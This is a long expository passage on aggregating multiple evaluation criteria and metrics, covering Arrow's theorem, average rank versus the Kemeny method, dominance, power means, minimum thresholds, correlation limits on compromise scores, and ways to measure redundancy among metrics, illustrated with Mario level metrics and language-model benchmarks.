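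If there are more than two candidates, no method satisfies all five conditions, so an evaluator has to decide which one to give up. Average rank violates independence, and majority comparison does not always produce a ranking. Using a single criterion violates only non-dictatorship.

Average rank violates Arrow's independence condition for the same reason, although that condition concerns changes in the rankings of a fixed set of candidates, not additions to the set. If Z and W move below X on the third criterion in the four-candidate example, every criterion still orders X and Y as before, but X's average rank drops from 2 to 1.33 and X takes the lead again.

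Philosophers disagree about whether independence is a reasonable requirement. The encyclopedia article notes that little has been said to justify it, and reports an objection by the political scientist Gerry Mackie that uses the 2000 US presidential election. The condition would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot. A defender of average rank could similarly argue that Z's position gives some information about the distance between X and Y.

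That argument is weaker for metrics than for voters, because the evaluator usually has the scores and can see the distance directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen similarly took the theorem to show that orderings alone contain too little information for satisfactory social choices. An average of scores on fixed scales doesn't change for X or Y when Z joins the pool. But the evaluator must decide how much of one score is worth how much of another, which ranks were meant to avoid. Rescaling each criterion to run from the lowest to the highest score in the pool would make the averages depend on the pool again.

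### The Kemeny method

The Kemeny method, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, combines majority comparison with a guarantee of a ranking. It considers every possible order of the candidates and counts, for each criterion, the pairs of candidates that the order and the criterion put in opposite positions. The order with the fewest such disagreements in total wins. In the example with four candidates, the two leading orders compare as follows:

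| Order | Disagreements with criteria 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Total of squared rank differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z, W | 0 + 0 + 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Y, X, Z, W | 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 | 10 |

The Kemeny method keeps X first, while average rank, which minimises the squared differences in the last column, puts Y first. Whenever majority comparison produces a complete ranking without ties, the Kemeny method gives the same ranking, so a new candidate can reverse an old result only if it creates a cycle. Arrow's theorem guarantees that such reversals can occur, because the Kemeny method satisfies the theorem's other four conditions.

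X stays in front because the first two criteria give identical rankings, so the third has no influence. Lederer and colleagues consider this unacceptable for many uses. If a traveller wants hotels sorted 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location, the Kemeny method sorts them only by price, because any ranking with more than half the weight determines the result.

They recommend a variant, also from Kemeny's original work, that squares each criterion's number of disagreements before adding them up. In their example of six hotels, the rankings by price and by rating disagree on ten pairs. With a 70% weight on price, the squared version follows price on seven of those pairs and rating on three. But squaring doesn't keep X ahead. The order X, Y, Z, W now scores 0 + 0 + 9 = 9, and Y, X, Z, W scores 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so Y overtakes X just as it does under average rank. In this example, we can't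 both give the third criterion some influence and keep X ahead.

The Kemeny method is also hard to compute, while average rank needs only sorting and addition. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, ten have more than 3.6 million, and the 153 Mario pairs have about 2 × 10²⁶⁹. Good algorithms avoid checking every order, but the problem is NP-hard even with four rankings, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast for every large pool.

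There is some evidence that the Kemeny method's extra computation improves the combined ranking in small pools. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six language models rank one another's answers to each question. They combined the rankings in several ways and compared the results with a ranking based on human votes. They recommend the Kemeny method as the closest match to the human ranking. On their set of general questions, its average Pearson correlation with that ranking was 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the Borda count. The average Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, was 0.36 for Kemeny and 0.35 for Borda. Both correlations varied widely between questions, with standard deviations of 0.35 or more, so this is weak evidence for preferring one method to the other.

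### Cycles and reversals in a language-model benchmark

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles and reversals in real results from HELM, an evaluation framework that records several metrics for each language model. The results cover 23 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Here the candidates are models instead of metrics, and the metrics are the criteria, but the mathematics is the same.

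They found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. All three models have an average rank of 2. The 51 subjects show that cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical comparison is cyclic, because a single cycle anywhere was enough to count a subject. The search covered every set of three from six metrics, and 22 models can form 1,540 trios.

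To test for reversals, Gordienko and colleagues averaged the ranks of the 15 most accurate models in each subject on accuracy, time and output length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 changed places. In high school world history, the new model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. This count is generous too, since a subject was included if just one of the 105 pairs among the original 15 models reversed. A reversal near the bottom of the ranking would matter little to someone who wants only the best model.

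Cycles were less common in a broader test covering 83 sets of three to nine models and 42 sets of metrics. Majority comparison produced a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With three metrics, the share fell from 98.3% for three models to 80.0% for nine.

Consistency also depends on which metrics are combined, and some of it comes from including near-identical ones. Four of the six metrics in this test are variants of accuracy. Sets with two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric gave a consistent ranking 99.9% of the time, but the two accuracy metrics form a majority on almost every pair, so the efficiency metric rarely affects the result. Sets with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics gave a consistent ranking 80.8% of the time.

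### When majority comparison is safe

Arrow's theorem assumes that any combination of rankings may occur. Gordienko and colleagues tested three patterns that rule out cycles. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged in one line so that every criterion ranks candidates lower the further they are, on either side, from its top-ranked candidate.

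In the MMLU subject of human aging, three models fit this pattern when placed on a line from a newer GPT-4 version through an older one to GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4 is the most accurate, the older GPT-4 gives the shortest answers, and GPT-3.5 is the fastest. The older GPT-4 doesn't come last on any of these metrics. This rules out a cycle, because in a cycle of three candidates each must come last on some criterion. Black proved that when an odd number of criteria fit this pattern, majority comparison always gives a ranking. The winner is the median, along the line, of the candidates that come first on each criterion, which here is the older GPT-4.

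The other two patterns do not involve a line. Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more candidates can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one whole group above the other. Different criteria may put different groups on top. Group separability also requires an odd number of criteria to guarantee a ranking. Rankings are distance-restricted to degree 1 if no two criteria disagree about more than one pair of candidates.

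None of these patterns prevents average rank from reversing two candidates. The rankings in the earlier example are single-peaked when the candidates are placed on a line in the order X, Y, Z, W, yet average rank still reverses X and Y. The patterns help only if the evaluator switches to majority comparison.

These patterns are also most common where an evaluator needs them least. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 99% of the combinations of models and metrics that used only accuracy metrics, but for only 33% of those that included speed or length. In a separate collection of 80 datasets, where seven classifiers were scored on accuracy, training time and prediction time, no dataset was single-peaked and four were group-separable. Majority comparison still gave a complete ranking on 40 of the 80, because the patterns are sufficient for a complete ranking but not necessary.

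Gordienko and colleagues therefore recommend checking the majority results directly if the patterns are absent. If there is no complete ranking, one candidate may still beat every other, as happened on another 21 of the 80 datasets. If no candidate does, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it, and choose within the group according to the evaluator's priorities. This works less well for large pools with conflicting criteria. In the Mario study, the group would contain at least 18 pairs: the pair of density and average height, the one pair that beats it, and the 16 that beat that second pair.

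### Significance tests on average ranks

Researchers who compare algorithms on many datasets often test whether the difference between two average ranks is statistically significant. For m algorithms and n datasets, the usual test divides the difference by √(m(m + 1) / 6n) and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Benavoli and colleagues advise against this test because both the difference and the divisor depend on the other algorithms in the pool.

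In one example, algorithms A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, so there is no reason to think either is better. Adding three more algorithms to the comparison gives A an average rank of 4 and B an average rank of 2.5. The difference of 1.5 exceeds the 1.4 needed for significance, so B counts as significantly better. A test based on average ranks can also miss a real difference. In a simulation where B really was better than A, a test that used only these two algorithms detected the difference 94% of the time. When three much stronger algorithms were included, the test based on average ranks detected it less than 5% of the time.

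Real data showed the same kind of inconsistency. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of the naive Bayes classifier on 54 datasets, each time alongside two other classifiers chosen from a set of five. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs.

They recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared, such as the sign test, which counts wins, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the differences. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 for the two classifiers regardless of which other algorithms were in the pool. When an evaluator compares several pairs of algorithms, these tests still need a correction for the number of comparisons.

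Switching to a different significance test won't help someone choosing metrics on three criteria. Even if one candidate beats another on all three, the two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, far above the usual limit of 0.05. The three criteria were also chosen deliberately, not sampled at random from a larger set, so it is unclear what a significant result would mean.

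## Candidates that do well on one criterion and badly on another

Withington and Tokarchuk expected much the same pairs of metrics to do well on all three of their criteria. Fitness independence and mutual correlation both reward levels that spread across the plot, and two unrelated axes are more likely than two similar ones to include one that correlates with any third metric. They found little agreement. The five best pairs on each criterion had mean ranks between 50 and 93 on the other two, where unrelated criteria would give about 77, the middle of 153 places. The criteria don't seem to oppose one another, but a high rank on one is a poor predictor of rank on the others, so pairs often do well on one criterion and badly on another.

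The table shows the five pairs with the best average rank and two pairs that came first on a single criterion. Each cell gives the score, with the rank among all 153 pairs in brackets.

| Pair of metrics | Fitness independence | Mutual correlation | Alternative metric correlation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and average height | 0.496 (3) | 0.985 (3) | 0.551 (39) | 15 |
| Pipes and density | 0.365 (26) | 0.947 (20) | 0.574 (22) | 22.7 |
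| Density and jumps per action | 0.456 (6) | 0.896 (29) | 0.530 (60) | 31.7 |
| Empty columns and average height | 0.396 (17) | 0.966 (12) | 0.522 (71) | 33.3 |
| Touching solid tiles and enemy deaths | 0.334 (45) | 0.737 (54) | 0.606 (4) | 34.3 |
| Density and jumps | 0.517 (1) | 0.885 (30) | 0.518 (77) | 36 |
| Empty tiles and longest jump | 0.056 (153) | 0.997 (1) | 0.583 (17) | 57 |

### Whether the conflict is real

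A bad rank can come from a fault in the calculation. Empty tiles and longest jump ranked last as a pair on fitness independence, which Withington and Tokarchuk attribute to a single level. That level had so many enemies that the fastest route was to bounce from one to the next, and Mario's longest jump lasted 148 frames (the game's units of time). In all the other levels it lasted between 0 and 62. The grid's 20 columns have to cover the full range, so each spans 148 / 20 = 7.4 frames. The other levels all fall in the first nine columns, and the next ten are empty. Even if every cell in the first nine columns held perfectly playable levels, the pair could score only 0.45.

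The outlier exaggerates the conflict, but the conflict would probably exist without it. With the outlier removed, a column would cover 3.1 frames and the same levels would spread over about 2.4 times as much of the grid. If the playability of the occupied cells stayed the same, the score would rise from 0.056 to about 0.13, barely more than the 0.124 of the pair in 132nd place. The count of empty tiles seems to be part of the problem, because its pairing with the number of jumps ranks 133rd on fitness independence, even though the number of jumps appears in both of the top two pairs.

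Capping extreme values before drawing the grid would limit their effect. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) recommends a cap based on the interquartile range for outliers in one of its measures.

The pair of density and jumps also has uneven ranks (1, 30 and 77), but most of this conflict comes from using ranks, because scores on alternative metric correlation are so close together. The pair scores only 0.033 less on this criterion than density and average height, which ranks 38 places higher, so an evaluator who saw only the scores would hardly consider this a weakness.

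### Removing dominated pairs

An evaluator can rule out some candidates without deciding how much each criterion matters. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The pair of density and average height dominates the pairs in third and fourth place by average rank, because it scores higher than both on all three criteria. Nobody who accepts the criteria has a reason to prefer either of those pairs to it. Average rank nevertheless puts both above the pair of touching solid tiles and enemy deaths, which no pair dominates.

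Dominance needs no weights and gives the same result with scores as with ranks, but it removes few candidates. Of the 17 pairs in the published top-five lists, 11 are undominated. These lists are enough to check the 17 pairs against all 153, because any pair that dominated one of the top five on a criterion would also be in that top five.

One of the 11 is the pair speed and longest jump, which ranks 132nd, 2nd and 128th on the three criteria. Its average rank of 87.3 is worse than the middle of the pool. The pair density and average height beats it by 0.37 on fitness independence and 0.10 on alternative metric correlation, but loses on mutual correlation by less than 0.001. An evaluator could ignore differences that small, but would then have to decide how large a difference must be to count. Adding criteria weakens dominance further, since each one gives a poor candidate another chance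 to beat better ones.

Zito and colleagues applied dominance to criteria that actually conflict. Technology companies often judge a product change by one main long-term measure, called a north star metric. This metric responds slowly and noisily, so companies look for a substitute that shows an effect within a short experiment. The substitute should be sensitive, meaning that it often shows a statistically significant effect, and it should agree with the north star's long-term movement. Across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, Zito and colleagues found that, among 70 metrics, the more sensitive ones tended to agree less with the north star.

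They searched for weighted sums of metrics that no other weighted sum dominated, a set called the Pareto front, instead of choosing one of the 70. The search produced substitutes that were eight times as sensitive as the north star metric and consistently moved in the same direction as it. Someone still has to choose a point on the front, but adding a new candidate can sometimes reduce the conflict between criteria. Withington and Tokarchuk similarly suggest that new or better-designed metrics might do well on all three of their criteria.

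### The same pairs under other rules

Three other rules put the seven pairs in different orders:

| Pair of metrics | Average rank | Worst rank | Product of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and average height | 15 | 39 | 0.269 | 0.496 |
| Pipes and density | 22.7 | 26 | 0.198 | 0.365 |
| Density and jumps per action | 31.7 | 60 | 0.217 | 0.456 |
| Empty columns and average height | 33.3 | 71 | 0.200 | 0.396 |
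| Touching solid tiles and enemy deaths | 34.3 | 54 | 0.149 | 0.334 |
| Density and jumps | 36 | 77 | 0.237 | 0.517 |
| Empty tiles and longest jump | 57 | 153 | 0.033 | 0.056 |

The worst-rank rule orders candidates by their worst rank on any criterion. Pipes and density comes first, with a worst rank of 26. This holds for all 153 pairs, even though Withington and Tokarchuk published ranks for only 17, because a pair's average rank can't exceed its worst rank. Any pair with a worst rank of 26 or better would therefore have an average rank of 26 or less. Only one other pair, density and average height, has an average that low, and its worst rank is 39.

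This rule guards against a very bad result on any one criterion, but it ignores every result except the worst. A pair with ranks of 27, 1 and 1 would lose to the pair of pipes and density, which has ranks of 26, 20 and 22. Because the rule uses ranks, it can also penalize a pair heavily for a small difference in score. It puts density and jumps sixth of the seven for this reason, since that pair's rank of 77 reflects only a small difference in score.

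Multiplying the three scores moves "density and jumps" up to second place and "pipes and density" down to fifth. "Density and jumps" rises mainly because the calculation uses scores instead of ranks. A plain average of the scores also puts it second, with 0.640 compared with 0.677 for "density and average height".

The product also has a weakness, because the ranking it gives depends on where each scale starts. Suppose an evaluator regards 0.5 as the least acceptable alternative metric correlation and subtracts it from every score. The score for touching solid tiles and enemy deaths falls from 0.606 to 0.106, and the score for density and jumps falls from 0.518 to 0.018. The first score was 1.2 times the second and is now almost six times as large. Touching solid tiles and enemy deaths had the second-lowest product of the seven and now has the highest. An average would keep the same order,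 because the subtraction lowers every average equally.

Ranking all 153 pairs by their lowest score puts density and jumps first. That pair's lowest score is 0.517, on fitness independence, and no pair scores higher on that criterion. But fitness independence is the lowest of the three scores for all seven pairs in the table, so the rule just sorts them by that criterion. Comparing raw scores across criteria makes sense only if a given score, such as 0.5, is equally good on each.

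### What each rule lets a good score make up for

The choice between these rules is a judgement about compensation, the extent to which a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, describe a family of averages that covers the main options. For k positive scores with equal weights, it is

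Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₖᵖ) / k)^(1/p)

The number p controls how much a high score on one criterion can compensate for a low score on another. With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the k-th root of the product of the k scores, which ranks candidates the same way as the product. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches −∞ it approaches the lowest score.

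The pair empty tiles and longest jump shows how much these settings differ. If its fitness independence fell by 0.001, from 0.0564 to 0.0554, its alternative metric correlation would have to rise by 0.001 to keep the ordinary average unchanged, by about 0.01 to keep the geometric mean unchanged, and by more than 0.1 to keep the harmonic mean unchanged. No rise could make up for the fall if only the lowest score counted.

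Averaging ranks, like averaging scores, lets a gain on one criterion offset an equal loss on another. A place gained makes up for a place lost, even if the candidate is already near the bottom on the criterion where it loses the place. Multiplying scores makes the trade proportional, so doubling one score cancels out halving another. The worst-rank rule uses only a candidate's worst rank, so better ranks on other criteria can't compensate for it. Dominance doesn't weigh gains against losses at all, which is why it leaves so many candidates.

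When every criterion is necessary, a high score on one should make up little for a low score on another. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI models on safety, security and privacy, describes a quality score for benchmarks that combines stability (how consistent the rankings are when the questions are generated again) with how well the benchmark separates the models it tests. A perfectly stable benchmark that separates no models is useless, so *SSP-Bench* uses the harmonic mean. With a stability of 1 and a separation score of 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.095, while the ordinary average is 0.525. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, multiply two properties of benchmarks for the same reason.

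The same reasoning applies only partly to the Mario criteria. A plot would not be worth drawing if it scored 0 on mutual correlation, because the second axis would repeat the first, or if it scored 0 on fitness independence, because it would contain no playable levels. A plot that scored 0 on alternative metric correlation could still show two qualities that a designer cares about. The case for limiting compensation is therefore stronger for the first two criteria than for the third, but none of the rules treats them differently unless the evaluator builds that in.

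The choice of rule often matters less than this variety suggests. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on invented data for ten countries. Most methods gave similar rankings. The differences mainly involved countries with unbalanced results and methods that derive their weights from the data.

Evaluators can look for unbalanced candidates by comparing the ordinary and geometric means of their scores. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use AI, reports both means and treats a large gap between them as a sign that other scores are offsetting a weak one. Among the seven Mario pairs, the gap is 0.22 for empty tiles and longest jump (means of 0.545 and 0.320) and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the other six pairs.

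A score of exactly 0 makes the geometric mean 0 whatever the other scores are. *The Token Efficiency Index* replaces zeros with 10⁻⁹ so that the calculation still works, but with three metrics this caps the geometric mean at 0.001, so in practice a zero still eliminates the candidate.

### Minimum thresholds

An evaluator can specify which weaknesses are unacceptable by setting a minimum for each criterion and ranking only the candidates that pass, but tiny differences near a minimum can then decide the result. If the minimum were 0.5 on all three Mario criteria, only one of the 153 pairs, density and jumps, would pass. The pair of density and average height would fail because its fitness independence is 0.496. With a minimum of 0.49, it would pass and have a better average rank than density and jumps.

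Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, give an example where thresholds and a weighted sum disagree. They scored 15 language-model benchmarks using results from 11 models. Two of the criteria were discriminability, which is how well a benchmark separates models, and capability alignment, which is high if smaller models rarely correctly answer questions that larger models of the same family get wrong. ARC, a set of science questions, had the best alignment of the 15 (0.87) and the worst discriminability (0.11).

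Part of this conflict may come from how easy ARC is. The models scored between 56% and 95%, and a smaller model has few chances to beat a larger one that rarely fails. High alignment may therefore reflect both how well the questions are designed and how easy they are for the larger models.

Qian and colleagues' overall score gives alignment a weight of 0.4, and discriminability and agreement with other benchmarks 0.3 each. They also recommend that benchmarks exceed 0.2 on discriminability and 0.6 on alignment. ARC ranks fourth with an overall score of 0.65, but it clearly fails the discriminability threshold. IFEval, which tests instruction following, passes both thresholds, although its overall score is only 0.58.

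Some of their results are also close to the pass threshold. DROP, a reading test, has a discriminability of 0.20 after rounding, so whether it passes depends on the next decimal place. OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, just passes on alignment with 0.61, but its score ranges from 0.39 to 0.93 across the four model families and is below 0.6 for two of them. A different choice of models could easily have made it fail.

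The minimums that Qian and colleagues recommend exclude a candidate that fails on any one criterion. A less strict rule drops a candidate only if it fails on several. *InfiX-V1* (2026) selects 23 benchmarks for evaluating an AI model. It keeps the most widely reported benchmarks unless they are near-duplicates, and drops those that are both rarely reported and of low measured quality. A popular benchmark can therefore be kept despite low quality, which is defensible if the purpose is to compare a new model with published results.

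Instead of excluding a candidate that fails a criterion, an evaluation can set the failing score to 0. This works only if the next step limits how much good scores can compensate for bad ones, as da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out. Multiplying the scores eliminates the candidate, but in an ordinary average, good scores elsewhere can still outweigh the 0. If the next step is average rank, excluding candidates can reverse the order of those that remain, because ranks depend on which candidates are in the pool.

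### The limit on any compromise

When two criteria disagree strongly, no combined score can represent both well. Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores on two criteria, standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. Let c be any combined score, standardised in the same way. The covariance of two quantities is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so

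corr(c, s₁) + corr(c, s₂) = cov(c, s₁ + s₂)

The variance of s₁ + s₂ is 1 + 1 + 2r, so its standard deviation is √(2 + 2r). As no correlation can be greater than 1, the right-hand side is at most √(2 + 2r). The smaller of the two correlations on the left can't be more than half of this:

smaller correlation ≤ √(2 + 2r) / 2 = √((1 + r) / 2)

A sum with equal weights reaches the limit, because c is then proportional to s₁ + s₂. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) gives this limit for sums with positive weights. The derivation here does not depend on how c is calculated, so the limit also applies to products and to the worst-rank rule.

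Sha and Zhao found a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark among 188 language models. No ranking of these models, by any rule, can therefore have a Spearman correlation above √(0.36 / 2) = 0.42 with both benchmarks. This limit depends on which models are included. Among all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, the correlation between the benchmarks was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87.

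The limit can be low even when criteria don't conflict. For two unrelated criteria, it is √(1/2) = 0.71. For three criteria, the same argument gives √((1 + 2r̄) / 3), where r̄ is the mean of the three pairwise correlations. This is 0.58 if the criteria are unrelated, as the Mario criteria roughly seem to be. An average rank alone is a fairly weak guide to how each pair did on the separate criteria.

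### How two overlapping criteria outvote a third

Overlapping criteria gain extra influence under equal weights, just as overlapping metrics do in an average. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who rates staff on standardised scores for publications, teaching and administrative work, each weighted one third. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither.

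The variance of the sum of the three scores is 3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. The covariance of this sum with publications is 1, and with either teaching or administration it is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. Squaring each covariance and dividing by 4.4 gives the squared correlation, which is the share of the variance in the overall rating that each score explains by itself. This is 1 / 4.4 = 0.23 for publications and 2.89 / 4.4 = 0.66 for teaching and for administration. Teaching has almost three times as much influence as publications, although the weights are equal.

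The dean could equalise the three correlations by giving publications a weight of 0.46 and the other two 0.27 each. Such a correction isn't always possible. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that, because of correlations among their components, often no set of non-negative weights could produce the stated importance.

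Navasardyan and Davtyan measured how much overlap between benchmarks can change a ranking. They averaged the scores of 51 AI models on 12 benchmarks of spatial and physical reasoning. Two pairs of benchmarks were close substitutes, with ρ = 0.88 and 0.86. When they replaced each pair with its mean and averaged again, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places. GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing to locations in images, rose nine places because two of the original benchmarks tested pointing. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present the new ranking as the correct one, since merging benchmarks is also a choice.

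Withington and Tokarchuk took the same risk by weighting their criteria equally. They expected fitness independence and mutual correlation to overlap. If the two had overlapped, the spread of levels across the plot would have largely decided the average rank, and the criterion they considered arguably the most important would have had the least influence. If two of the three criteria were identical, average rank would give what they measure two thirds of the weight, and a product of scores would square their shared score. The worst-rank rule, dominance and minimum thresholds give the same results whether a criterion appears once or twice.

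## Measuring how much metrics repeat one another

The usual first step in finding overlap between metrics is to build a correlation matrix, a table with a row and a column for each metric and the correlation between two metrics in each cell. Eighteen metrics give 153 different correlations, too many to judge by eye.

### Grouping metrics by correlation

Hierarchical clustering sorts the metrics into groups. It converts each correlation into a distance, d = 1 − ρ, so two metrics that order items identically are 0 apart and two uncorrelated ones are 1 apart. Each metric starts as its own group, and the method repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are within a distance the evaluator chose.

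The result depends on how the method measures the distance between groups. Suppose metrics A and B correlate at 0.9, B and C at 0.7, and A and C at 0.5. A and B merge first, at a distance of 0.1. C is then 0.3 from B and 0.5 from A. Single linkage uses the smaller distance, complete linkage the larger one, and average linkage their mean of 0.4. If merging stops at 0.35, single linkage puts all three metrics in one group, while the other two methods leave C out. Complete linkage is the safest for finding duplicates, because it keeps every pair in a group within the chosen distance.

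Search-engine researchers clustered metrics well before language-model benchmarks existed. *How many performance measures to evaluate information retrieval systems?* (Baccini, Déjean and Lafage, 2012) found that 130 measures of search quality formed seven groups, using results from TREC, a series of evaluations in which research groups run their systems on the same queries. *Correlation and prediction of high-cost information retrieval evaluation metrics using deep learning* points out that the study used only yes-or-no judgements of relevance. With such judgements, a metric called expected reciprocal rank becomes identical to plain reciprocal rank, as *Correlation, Prediction and Ranking of Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Gupta, Kutlu and colleagues) notes.

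Metrics can also cluster together because they measure in the same way. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and clustered those for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). The groups followed the format of the answers more than the quality being tested. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark was grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks, not with the refusal benchmarks in which a language model scores free-text answers. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, a shared format had twice the effect on their correlation as a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). An evaluator who kept one benchmark from each group might therefore keep one per format and lose a quality that matters.

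Evaluators must also decide how to treat negative correlations. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores for refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model also refuses harmless ones. Two such benchmarks are far apart under the distance d = 1 − ρ but close under d = 1 − |ρ|. The latter is better for finding redundancy, because either score predicts the other. But Sha and Zhao advise keeping benchmarks with strong negative correlations, because together they show a trade-off that a new model might avoid.

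### Predicting each metric from all the others

Clustering compares metrics two at a time, so it can miss a metric that several others reproduce together. Suppose a level generator places gaps and enemies independently, and each count has a variance of 1. A third metric, hazards, is the total number of gaps, enemies and a few rarer dangers, whose count has a variance of 0.1. Hazards then has a variance of 2.1, and its correlation with either count is 1 / √2.1 = 0.69. Each count alone explains 1 / 2.1 = 48% of the variation in hazards. Because the two counts are independent, together they explain 2 / 2.1 = 95%.

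This combined share is R², the proportion of a metric's variation that the best weighted sum of the other metrics reproduces. The remainder, 1 − R², is the metric's marginal information. Sha and Zhao recommend checking that a new benchmark correlates below 0.7 with every existing one. Hazards would pass that check even though its marginal information is only 5%. If the generator places fewer enemies when it places more gaps, so that the two counts correlate at −0.5, hazards correlates at only 0.48 with each count, but R² is still 91%.

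An average of pairwise correlations can understate redundancy even more. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark question's redundancy as its mean absolute correlation with the other questions. In a pool of 21 metrics, one that exactly duplicates another and is uncorrelated with the other 19 would have a mean of only 1 / 20 = 0.05, although its R² is 1. The paper's method also compares questions pair by pair, which would catch the duplicate but not the hazard count.

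Inverting the correlation matrix gives R² for every metric at once. If cⱼ is the entry for metric j on the diagonal of the inverse,

R²ⱼ = 1 − 1 / cⱼ

In the first example, c is 21 for hazards, which gives an R² of 0.95, and 11 for both gaps and enemies, which gives 0.91. All three metrics look redundant, but discarding them all would leave nothing. Once hazards is removed, the R² of gaps falls to 0. Evaluators therefore have to remove one metric at a time and recalculate R² after each removal.

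R² is also misleading unless there are many more items than metrics. With p predictors and n items, even random predictors give an expected R² of p / (n − 1). This is 0.2% for the seventeen other metrics and 9,015 levels of the Mario study. Desai and colleagues kept 48 of their benchmarks for most analyses, and regressing one of these on the other 47 across 53 models would give an R² of about 47 / 52 = 90% by chance. Testing the prediction on items not used to fit it avoids this problem. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) does this by dividing the models into ten groups, estimating the correlations from nine and predicting the scores of the tenth.

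Gupta and colleagues made a similar test with search metrics. They fitted weighted sums to results from five older TREC collections and applied them to three newer ones. One target was R-precision, the share of relevant documents among the first R results, where R is the number of relevant documents that exist for the query. These are the R² values:

| Metrics used to predict R-precision | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
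|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in the first 100 results | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus rank-biased precision | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus a geometric mean of average precision | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Rank-biased precision gives less weight to results further down the list, which fewer users reach. Adding it makes a large difference in every year. The 2012 figures look better than they should because Gupta and colleagues chose the combinations that worked best on that collection.

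Some of their R² values are negative, which means that predicting the average score for every system would have been more accurate. When they predicted the metric bpref from nDCG on the 2014 collection, R² was −1.17, yet the predicted and actual rankings of the systems agreed closely, with a Kendall's τ of 0.92. Bpref therefore added little there for someone who reports only a ranking, although its values couldn't have been recovered from nDCG.

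### Effective dimensionality

R² describes one metric at a time. Effective dimensionality describes a whole set, by counting how many independent directions of variation it behaves as if it had. The calculation starts with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the metrics that varies most across the items, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues, λ, of the covariance matrix, a table of the metrics' variances and covariances. Then

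effective dimensionality = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If all the variation lies along one direction, the result is 1. If k directions share it equally, the result is k.

The metrics should have the same variance before this calculation. Two unrelated metrics with variances of 100 and 1 have an effective dimensionality of 101² / (100² + 1²) = 1.02, because the first swamps the second. After standardising, the result is 2. The covariance matrix is then the correlation matrix, and the formula becomes much simpler. The eigenvalues add up to k, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. If every pair of metrics correlates at ρ, that sum is k + k(k − 1)ρ², so

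effective dimensionality = k² / (k + k(k − 1)ρ²) = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)

Six metrics that all correlate with one another at 0.9 count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.81) = 1.19 independent metrics. Their correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 5.5 and five of 0.1, which give the same result, 6² / (30.25 + 0.05) = 1.19.

| Correlation between every pair | 6 metrics | 20 metrics | Limit for very many metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
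| 0 | 6 | 20 | none |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The limit is 1 / ρ², so at a correlation of 0.7 even a thousand metrics count as only about two.

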